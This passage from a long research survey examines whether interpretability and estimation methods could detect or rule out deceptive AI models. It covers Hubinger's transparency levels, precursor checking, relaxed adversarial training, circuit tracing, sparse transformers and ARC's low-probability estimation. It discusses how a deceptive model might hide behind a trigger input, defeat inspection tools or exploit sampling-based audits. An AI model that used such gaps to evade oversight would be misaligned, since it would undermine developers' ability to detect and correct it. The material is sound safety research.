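Level 4 is the first to require claims about the whole model, such as whether it contains a search algorithm or knowledge of a given fact anywhere. Researchers would only have to establish these claims for models that ordinary training produces, and they could choose architectures that make this easier. Hubinger thinks the most achievable route is to use level 3 tools, which are robust to training. Developers could train a model to be transparent everywhere and then check it, which should be easier than understanding a model that wasn't trained to be transparent.

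### Why levels 4 and 5 are not enough

At level 4, the tool's answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the model isn't deceptive. Developers can't rely on the answer unless they already know that, and the tool can't establish it. If they use the tool to look for deception and find none, the model may be safe, or it may be deceptive, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. Level 5 adds an account of training but keeps the condition, so it has the same problem. Hubinger therefore questions whether developers could ever rely on either level by itself.

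Both would still be useful against other faults. Olah, an interpretability researcher, compares inspection before deployment to a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf. If developers find that a model has learned the wrong thing, they can throw it away and try again. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* makes the same exception for models that actively deceive the tools.

### Level 6 and precursor checking

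Level 6 also covers only non-deceptive models, but Hubinger calls it the tipping point at which he would start to believe that solving alignment is "solidly within reach". He reasons that developers could use it to prevent deception without having to detect it. They would look for a precursor, something a model needs before it can become deceptive, and train that away. His example is long-range planning. A model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later has to plan far ahead, so a model that never does might have no reason to deceive.

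The argument goes step by step through training:

1. At the start, the model is too simple to be deceptive, so the tools work on it.
2. The developers penalise the precursor. Because the tools are robust to training, this removes the precursor instead of hiding it.
3. Without the precursor the model can't become deceptive, so the tools will still work after the next training step.

If the argument holds at every step, the developers never have to inspect a deceptive model, so it doesn't matter if their inspections would fail completely on one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes a similar argument, that a guarantee only needs to hold for models that training could pass through.

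This works only if the precursor is necessary for deception. If a model can become deceptive some other way, developers could remove the precursor perfectly and still end up with a deceptive model. Their tools would then be unreliable, so they might get no warning. Hubinger raises this problem for his own example. A model that only looks a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself, and together they could behave much like a single long-range planner.

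The precursor also has to appear early enough for an inspection to catch it before the model becomes deceptive. Suppose developers inspect a model every 1,000 training steps, and it starts planning far ahead at step 40,100 and becomes deceptive at step 40,600. By the inspection at step 41,000, the tools may no longer work. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests using an older, trusted version of the model to help oversee the newer ones. The overseer would search the training history for where the fault first appeared, and developers would retrain from just before that point. If the fault persists once it has appeared, repeatedly halving the range would find the first faulty version among 1,000 saved ones in about ten inspections.

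Removing a precursor could also make a model less useful. Developers want models that can carry out long projects, and such projects seem to require planning. In his 2021 proposal, Hubinger considered a related property, myopia, in which a model's aims concern only its next output. In principle, a model could reason about next year without having any aims for it. A tool that checks for myopia would therefore have to distinguish a model's knowledge about the future from its aims for the future, which is probably harder than detecting whether the model plans at all.

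### How developers would use level 6

Hubinger's example of a training method that needs this level is relaxed adversarial training, which he developed from a proposal by Christiano. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary finds inputs on which the model misbehaves, and developers penalise the model for misbehaving. But the adversary can't construct every dangerous input. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when it is shown the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. In the relaxed version, the adversary only has to describe such an input, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".

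An overseer then estimates how much risk that situation contributes:

risk from the situation = P(the situation occurs in use) × P(the model misbehaves, given the situation)

If the situation has a 1% chance of occurring and the model has a 50% chance of misbehaving in it, the total risk is at least 0.5%. The penalty depends on the largest risk of this kind that the adversary can find. The overseer can't estimate the chance of misbehavior by running the model, since nobody can supply the input, so it has to examine the model's internals. Because the overseer's estimate affects training, the tools that produce it have to be robust to training.

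Developers would also have to know which properties to ask for. Hubinger expects this to be easier than the interpretability work, because people have already described some kinds of model that seem quite safe, such as one that only translates what it knows into answers and one that simulates alignment researchers. These descriptions are still far from definitions that a tool could check.

The last two levels apply to models that are already deceptive. Hubinger expects both to be harder than level 6, because he thinks a deceptive model would be a harder adversary than gradient descent. He calls level 8 the "holy grail", but a commenter suggested that it is a little more than people need, since they could prevent deception instead of undoing it. Hubinger agreed that level 6 should be enough, so the levels above it are not his target, though they would matter if precursor checking failed or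 if developers had to repair a deceptive model that someone else had trained.

### Objections to the tree's structure

One commenter found "best-case" and "worst-case" confusing and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive". Those names describe the logical distinction better because they refer to how much of the model a claim covers. But "worst-case" suggests an adversary, which suits the two highest levels better than level 4.

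The same commenter objected more seriously that progress on parts mostly doesn't address the hard part of understanding the whole. On this view, researchers first need to find chunks of a network that interact with the rest only through some limited channel, so that they can rule out every other interaction. They then need a reliable way to connect structures inside the network with the things in the world they represent. Explaining more attention heads doesn't enable researchers to do either, on this view. The commenter also doubted that understanding training would help much in building tools that are robust to training. Hubinger welcomed the disagreement and repeated his invitation to draw other trees, but didn't answer these points in detail.

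The objection seems strong, partly because Hubinger's lower levels only require tools that work for most parts or most properties. Suppose a model has 10,000 components and a tool is robust to training on 99.9% of them. That would easily count as success at level 3, but training could still hide something in the other ten. This suggests that the arrow from parts to the whole leaves out at least one important step. The lower levels are still useful, since researchers can hardly recognise an isolated chunk without understanding some of what is in it.

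Another comment raised the possibility of automating that step by training a helper network to imitate human interpreters and running it over every component. This would work if people have left some components unexplained only for lack of time, and those components are about as hard to explain as the rest. The discussion suggests that they are probably harder, so a helper trained on the easier ones may not generalise to them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) also argues that even AI research agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could make systematic errors that nobody detects, and that people could combine correct results into an overconfident assessment. For example, an automated audit might explain 10,000 components correctly and still miss a mechanism formed by their interactions.

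The missing ninth level also drew criticism. Hubinger argues that if researchers understood training well enough, a deceptive model could never evade them, because they would always see it planning to. A commenter replied that this shows only one way to succeed. Researchers might also be able to inspect a finished deceptive model without knowing how it formed, and then the tree would need another branch. Such a method would matter to an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

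Another objection is that the models themselves change. A commenter guessed that researchers could reach level 6 quickly if they only had to interpret small networks that classify simple images, such as handwritten digits. That might not help with language models, and success with today's transformers might not carry over to a new architecture or training method. Researchers would then have to keep up with new models while also advancing through the tree's levels. So any claim about which level the field has reached needs to specify the models.

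*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is more optimistic that progress on one model will help with the next. It suggests that studying an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's early language model, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Methods that can't scale to the largest models could still help, because researchers might find recurring structures in small models and use them to improve their methods. This argument is plausible for larger models of the same design, but weaker for models that work differently.

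A comment on *Transparency Trichotomy* argues that inspection, training and architecture all face the same problem, which is that nobody knows what "understanding a model" means precisely enough to train on it safely. For example, researchers may recognise that some features act as filters without being able to tell whether those filters together implement a search. The post's author agreed that the post made almost no progress on this problem. The problem applies equally to the tech tree, since every level assumes some standard for a correct explanation.

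### Later ways of ordering the work

Some later research agendas organise the work differently. Sharkey and colleagues group the field's open problems into methods, applications and socio-technical challenges. This helps people choose a problem to work on, but doesn't show which kind of assurance each solution would provide. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides approaches to transparency by what developers would build. They could build transparent agents from opaque components, make the components less opaque, or move to a new kind of AI. Two of these approaches involve architecture, which Hubinger's tree mostly omits.

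*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out eight research questions that form a pipeline. Domain experts would ask about a model's behaviour, receive explanations in terms of their own field and then instruct corrections, without needing to know how the model works internally. A doctor could use such a system to find and correct a fault in a medical model long before anyone reached level 4. But the system would start from the questions experts think to ask, so even a very good version might miss a mechanism that nobody suspected.

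## How much of a model's typical behaviour can be explained today?

Nobody can yet explain most of what a large language model does, even on ordinary inputs. In one of the most detailed studies of a commercial model, researchers at Anthropic got what they considered a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Small models trained to be readable yield more complete explanations, but so far only for simple tasks. These results are hard to compare without knowing how researchers tested them, because an explanation that passes an easy test may completely fail a strict one.

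### How researchers test an explanation

Ablating everything outside a circuit shows whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. Researchers can also ablate only the circuit, and if the model then fails at the task, the circuit was necessary. Both results depend on what replaces the ablated activations. A common choice is mean ablation, which replaces them with each component's average activation. If the average is taken only over sentences about years, it still carries the information that a number should come next, so part of the answer comes from outside the circuit. An average over all kinds of text provides much less of this information, which makes the test stricter.

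Ablation can also mislead because networks show self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for a missing one. A researcher who removes an important component may see little change and conclude that it hardly matters. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites self-repair as one reason robust explanations have proved hard in practice as well as in theory.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what each component supposedly does. Suppose a researcher believes that one attention head passes on only the starting year. For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", they can replace the head's output with its output on another sentence that starts from 1973. If the researcher is right, the model's answer shouldn't get worse. They make such swaps throughout the circuit, and give the supposedly irrelevant components values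 from random sentences. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The explanation may still have faults even if performance doesn't drop, because swaps that help can offset swaps that hurt.

In a third kind of test, researchers replace a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model performs. A stricter version tests the features' written labels, such as "French text", as well as the features themselves. Somebody predicts how active each feature will be after reading only its label, and the researchers put these predictions into the model.

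Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can come up with, so they have to use weaker ones to see any progress. He doesn't specify the metrics or give individual results, so others can't check his summary. But it is consistent with the fact that some toy models in a collection called AlgZoo remain unexplained, even though they have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

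An explanation can score zero and still be mostly correct. If a computation has 100 steps and an explanation has a 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A test that fails whenever any step is wrong would therefore give this explanation almost no credit. The explanation could still be of some use to a person debugging a model, but it would be much less useful to a person who needs to know that nothing is missing.

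### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

The quarter of prompts comes from a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of an MLP block from its input. It therefore replaces a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes activations at one point. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and E and D are learned matrices, then

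features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs and penalizes the use of many features at once.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the features gives a "replacement model". The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts from varied text, but kept only those where the original model was right and less than 80% confident. This leaves out easy tokens, on which the match would probably be better. It also leaves out the original model's mistakes, so the figure doesn't show whether the replacement reproduces them.

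To study one prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term wherever the reconstruction falls short. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but only because the error terms restore what was missing. From it they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

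In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step here. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account describes only part of what happens, even on this short prompt.

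The 25% figure is a share of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues happened to try, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain. They also judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they warn that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For example, they found that the model sometimes picks a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or the transcoder lacked the right features.

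Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of changing the real model. When they ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. In a broader test, they made the same change in the error-corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew much larger over further layers. The graphs therefore seem to predict nearby effects fairly well, but effects through long chains of computation much less well.

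The graphs leave out some mechanisms by design. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the more interesting fact that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt". By default, the graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where the model's behaviour depended on one feature keeping another inactive.

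Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. The results are therefore less likely to be specific to one laboratory's models, but the gaps remain.

Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the important computation in a safety audit. They think that finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit catches a quarter of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the chance of deception from 20% to 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. The hypothetical inspection that caught 95% of deceptive models lowered it to 1.2%.

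### What the dictionaries leave out

Neither sparse autoencoders nor transcoders reproduce a model's activations perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features, even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total. They call the model's mechanisms that their features don't capture "dark matter".

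These error figures are averages over layers and ordinary text, and the error on a particular input can be far worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, with scrambled spelling and capitals, to write malware that would search files for passwords. The model refused, but almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Their method had an average error of around a fifth, but it failed almost completely on this odd input, which is the kind that safety researchers care about.

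The failure was at least visible, because the error terms showed that the explanation was incomplete. Researchers can therefore use the error as a warning, but only on inputs they have, which don't include the trigger in Hilton's 2032 model.

A larger dictionary reduces the error but tends to split features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature for producing that word, but no single feature was active on all twelve. A narrow feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, so the general feature might be active for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The label "American cities" would then be right most of the time but wrong for those two cities.

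Ameisen and colleagues point out that a dictionary with no error on its training text could still have large errors on other text, because it may match the model only on the training text.

Two-digit addition avoids this difficulty because it has only 10,000 possible questions. Researchers can run all of them and see exactly when each feature is active, so they don't need to generalise from a sample. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wondered whether researchers could cover all relevant inputs with small regions like this, each with its own explanation. The problem is the number of regions, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

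### Training models to be easier to read

OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero and compared them with ordinary dense models that predict text about equally well (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For each simple task they tested, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models, averaged across tasks. Removing only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

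Gao compares this with a 2022 circuit for naming the recipient of an object, the task on which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso later found large worst-case gaps. The 2022 circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total, and its explanation didn't cover the MLP blocks. Gao reports that the sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The newer test was also stricter, because its mean ablations used averages over general text rather than over task-specific sentences.

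This seems like real progress, though the comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model, while OpenAI's trained theirs to be explainable. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. His colleagues have tried training a sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. If that works well, researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one, but they would also need to show that both use the same mechanisms.

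The 16-fold figure is an average over tasks that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how readable the rest of the network is. Gao wrote that randomly selected neurons and connections were generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines this more directly by testing single weights in several small models, including one trained on computer code. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed its checks, far more than in dense models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may not cover its other roles.

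The zero weights in a sparse model may matter more for worst-case claims than the weights that have been explained. A neuron with a zero weight from a channel can't read that channel directly on any input, however unusual. To a small degree, this gives the model the kind of narrow connections between parts that let people rule things out in ordinary software. But information can still reach the neuron by other routes, and nobody has trained a sparse model that competes with the largest dense ones.

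### The concepts a model is ready to put into words

A more recent approach looks for the concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens measures how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, now and at later positions in the text:

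J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position where the change occurs and t′ is the position where researchers measure its effect. They average over 1,000 prompts, so the result reflects what a pattern of activations generally makes the model likely to say. Applying J_ℓ to the activations on a new input gives a ranked list of tokens. In one test, the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither word appeared in the output.

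About 25 of these token directions are typically active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of patterns they can form. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so by that measure the lens leaves out most of what happens in the model.

Variance is a poor guide to importance, however. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to change its answer by swapping one concept's representation for another's. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger part outside it did so in 5%. When they removed the strongest J-space directions, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it became much worse at multi-step reasoning,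 translation and writing sonnets.

The J-space seems to hold much of what the model uses for flexible reasoning, and much less of what it does automatically. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss a harmless example. Language models keep count of the characters in a line so they can break it in the right place, but that count doesn't enter the J-space unless the task explicitly requires it.

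Gurnee and colleagues worry that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. The lens can also miss a concept that has no single-token name, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. They therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan would have to appear there.

Nanda replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In his commentary, he predicts that the lens will be moderately useful in audits, mostly for suggesting hypotheses. He doesn't expect it to reliably flag everything important, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

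### Could a complete list of features rule out danger?

Tools for describing typical behaviour might still support a worst-case claim if researchers could list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous, an idea called enumerative safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wants to make claims such as "a model will never lie", but observes that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution. A complete set of features might let researchers cover all of the model's behaviour. He calls the idea "vague, highly speculative", and thinks it would require solving the problems of scale in large models and superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

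Checking a model's features is attractive because there are far fewer features than possible inputs. Nobody could test 10^47 prompts, but a computer that checked one feature per second would get through 30 million in about a year. Finding no harmful features would show that the model is safe only if the list of features is complete, their labels remain accurate on unusual inputs, and harmless features don't combine into something harmful.

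Current dictionaries are clearly incomplete, and they are especially likely to lack rare features because they are trained to reduce average error. Leaving out a feature that is active on one token in a billion hardly changes that error, and leaving out one that is never active on the training text doesn't change it at all.

Labels have a similar weakness. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at text on which it is active, and Ameisen and colleagues say that these labels are typically much too coarse to account for the feature's exact activations. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example is active on text about law and government in Texas. Only the link to Texas mattered for the question about the capital, but the legal side might matter on another prompt. A label can therefore be good enough for every example a researcher has seen and still leave out what the feature does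 on an input that causes harm.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes the remaining assumption. He argues that features aren't good or bad in themselves, just as knowing how dangerous individual atoms are tells you little about how dangerous something built from them is. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so a deception feature is weak evidence that the model is deceptive. The objection seems right about lists that contain only single features.

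There are also far too many combinations of features to check. At a million per second, checking every group of three among 30 million features would take over 140 million years. Olah hopes that structure among the features will make this kind of work manageable. For example, features that respond to a particular token in a particular language form a family that people could understand as a whole. This would help a great deal with describing a model, but it is less reassuring when searching for danger, because the dangerous feature might be an exception to its family's pattern.

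Researchers could also examine only the features that the model actually connects. Ameisen and colleagues tried to map these connections for all inputs at once, and found that most of the map was hard to understand because many connections were meaningless interference. They filtered it by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight from i to j = V_ij × average(a_i × a_j) / average(a_j)

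V_ij is the original weight, and a_i and a_j are the activations of the two features. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But if two features are never active together in the sample, the adjusted weight is zero, however large V_ij is. A harmful mechanism that needs a rare coincidence of two ordinary features would therefore disappear from the adjusted weights, though it would remain in the original weights among a very large number of meaningless connections.

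## Can anything be proved or estimated about a whole model without sampling?

A network's weights determine what it does on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. In principle, researchers could work out how a model behaves from its weights, without sampling inputs. So far they can prove such results only for very small models. Estimates can be made for larger models, and are already much more efficient than sampling, but only for some untrained networks.

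### Proofs about small transformers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement. For a neural network, the requirement might be that it answers correctly on at least 95% of a specified set of inputs, and the simplest proof is to run it on all of them. If a model has to name the largest of four whole numbers from 1 to 64, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. With ten numbers there are about 10^18 inputs, which would take over 36,000 years to check at a million per second.

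Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used 102 proof strategies to prove lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. For example, if a researcher can show that an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and that the model outputs whatever the head attends to, the proof can check how the head treats each pair of numbers. There are only 4,096 pairs, however many numbers the model receives.

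Short proofs tend to prove less, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't examine, and these assumptions add up. Suppose 1,000 small terms that look like noise can each change an output score by up to 0.01. A proof that doesn't examine how they combine has to allow for all of them pushing the score in the same direction, for a total change of 10. If the terms were independent, the total would usually be around 0.3 or less. Gross and colleagues identified this build-up of seemingly structureless errors as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models. Examining how the terms combine would tighten the limit but make the proof much longer.

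The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but its approach gives up the certainty of a proof. Its methods can assume that two quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to a model that finds the largest of several numbers. Wu wanted to estimate the average probability the model gives to the right answer, whereas a proof would have to guarantee a minimum. The estimate may be wrong, but making it doesn't require assuming the worst about every unexplained term.

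### A catastrophe too rare to sample

ARC's main practical interest is low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of an output that is too rare to turn up in a sample. The problem has three ingredients: a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that returns 1 if an output is of the bad kind and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

p = probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D

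If the chance p of a bad output is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no bad output. We therefore can't use them to distinguish a chance of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, and the rule of three gives the same upper limit for both.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how developers could use such an estimate in training. They would first build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several language models that carefully investigate each output. An adversary would then adjust the distribution D to maximize p, while the developers adjusted the model to minimize it. This is close to Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary has to describe a dangerous input but not construct it.

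The scheme has two main weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, and then a low p would mean little. Even with a perfect detector, somebody has to calculate p, and sampling won't work if catastrophes are rare. Most of ARC's recent work is on calculating p.

To illustrate how structure could help, ARC supposes that the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model and the distribution shows that the three are independent. The joint rate is then

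10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

Measuring this directly would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million in total. Three million would give only a rough answer, since each condition would turn up about once. Reducing the error in each rate to about 10% would take 100 million samples per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^18.

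The estimate depends almost entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the real rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and measuring each condition separately would never reveal the mistake. A deceptive model might well produce this pattern, because a single decision to misbehave could cause all three conditions at once. The example shows how useful knowledge of a model's structure can be, but someone still has to obtain that knowledge and make sure it is correct.

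### Rare outputs in trained transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They used eight distributions of inputs, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and chose tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the chosen token.

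Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution Q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

p = average of [D(x) / Q(x)] × C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from Q

D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the old and new distributions. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a certain word appears, which happens in one input in a million. If a researcher samples inputs so that half contain the word, each failure counts as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002 of a failure. Half the samples fail, so the estimate is one in a million, which is the true rate. To find a suitable Q, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the target token's score.

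Another method, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. The best version tested splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

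Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat naive sampling. The importance sampling method that treats each token separately did better on smaller models, while the one that allows for interactions between tokens did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are more likely to have complex behaviours that depend on several tokens together.

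This result is slightly disappointing for anyone who wants an alternative to searching for bad inputs. Importance sampling works by finding inputs that cause the rare output, so it is likely to fail when nobody can find one. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that hash's probability as 2^-256 by treating the output as random.

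The experiment was also much simpler than the problem that motivates it. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in real text, and the event was a single output token. Developers could block a single known token, but the outputs people worry about involve long sequences of text or actions, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since concentrated on a more general conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle. As Hilton describes it, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the structure of the computation should be able to estimate it at least as well. An estimate from such an algorithm is called a mechanistic estimate.

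Stated more fully in ARC's account, the principle is that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the network's weights has a short explanation π that G can use. For any tolerance ε, the estimator should satisfy two conditions:

running time of G ≤ a constant × (1/ε²) × the time to run the network once

average over c of (G's estimate for c − true value for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of the output for c

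Sampling would need 1/ε² runs to be this accurate, so the conditions require G to match sampling in speed and accuracy. The variable c is a randomly chosen context that is part of the input. Without c, π could just contain the answer. An explanation that helps with many randomly chosen questions has to contain information about how the network works.

The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a term that ARC hasn't managed to define formally. One ARC researcher's working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep 0 as its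 estimate for the unchecked inputs until it had a reason to expect 1 there, so its estimate of the average would be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001.

Sampling assumes that a model behaves on other inputs as it does on test inputs, and a deceptive model exploits that assumption. An estimator that doesn't assume this can give the wrong answer when the output really is always 1, but ARC believes that there is then a short explanation of why, and that the estimator would give the right answer once it had that explanation.

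A second example in *Competing with sampling* shows why the conjecture is plausible. A circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, and a crude analysis predicts 0.5. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 samples. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can compute the exact average by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

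Matching sampling is a weak standard for very rare events. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. With 10,000 samples, the expected squared error of sampling is about 10^-9 / 10^4 = 10^-13. Always answering "zero" has a squared error of only 10^-18, yet it gives developers no information about the risk. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. This hope is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the principle itself. The accuracy condition is also an average over contexts, so it permits large errors on a few of them.

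People need not be able to understand the explanation. Only the estimator has to use it, so it might be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC's programme differs in this way from most interpretability research, which aims at a partial understanding that people can share.

An explanation is also of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a version of the conjecture in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as the network develops. It tracks the training mainly because a finished network's structure could be hidden too well for anyone to recover it from the weights. The second algorithm would take about as long as the training itself, so it would roughly double the cost of a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

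### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks over inputs from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), without running the networks on any inputs. The weights were random, as they are before training.

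Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of all the activations in a layer at once. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For a standard Gaussian, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
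2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants after each matrix multiplication.
3. Approximate the effect of the activation function with a series of polynomials, and update the cumulants again.
4. Repeat for every layer, then read off the average output.

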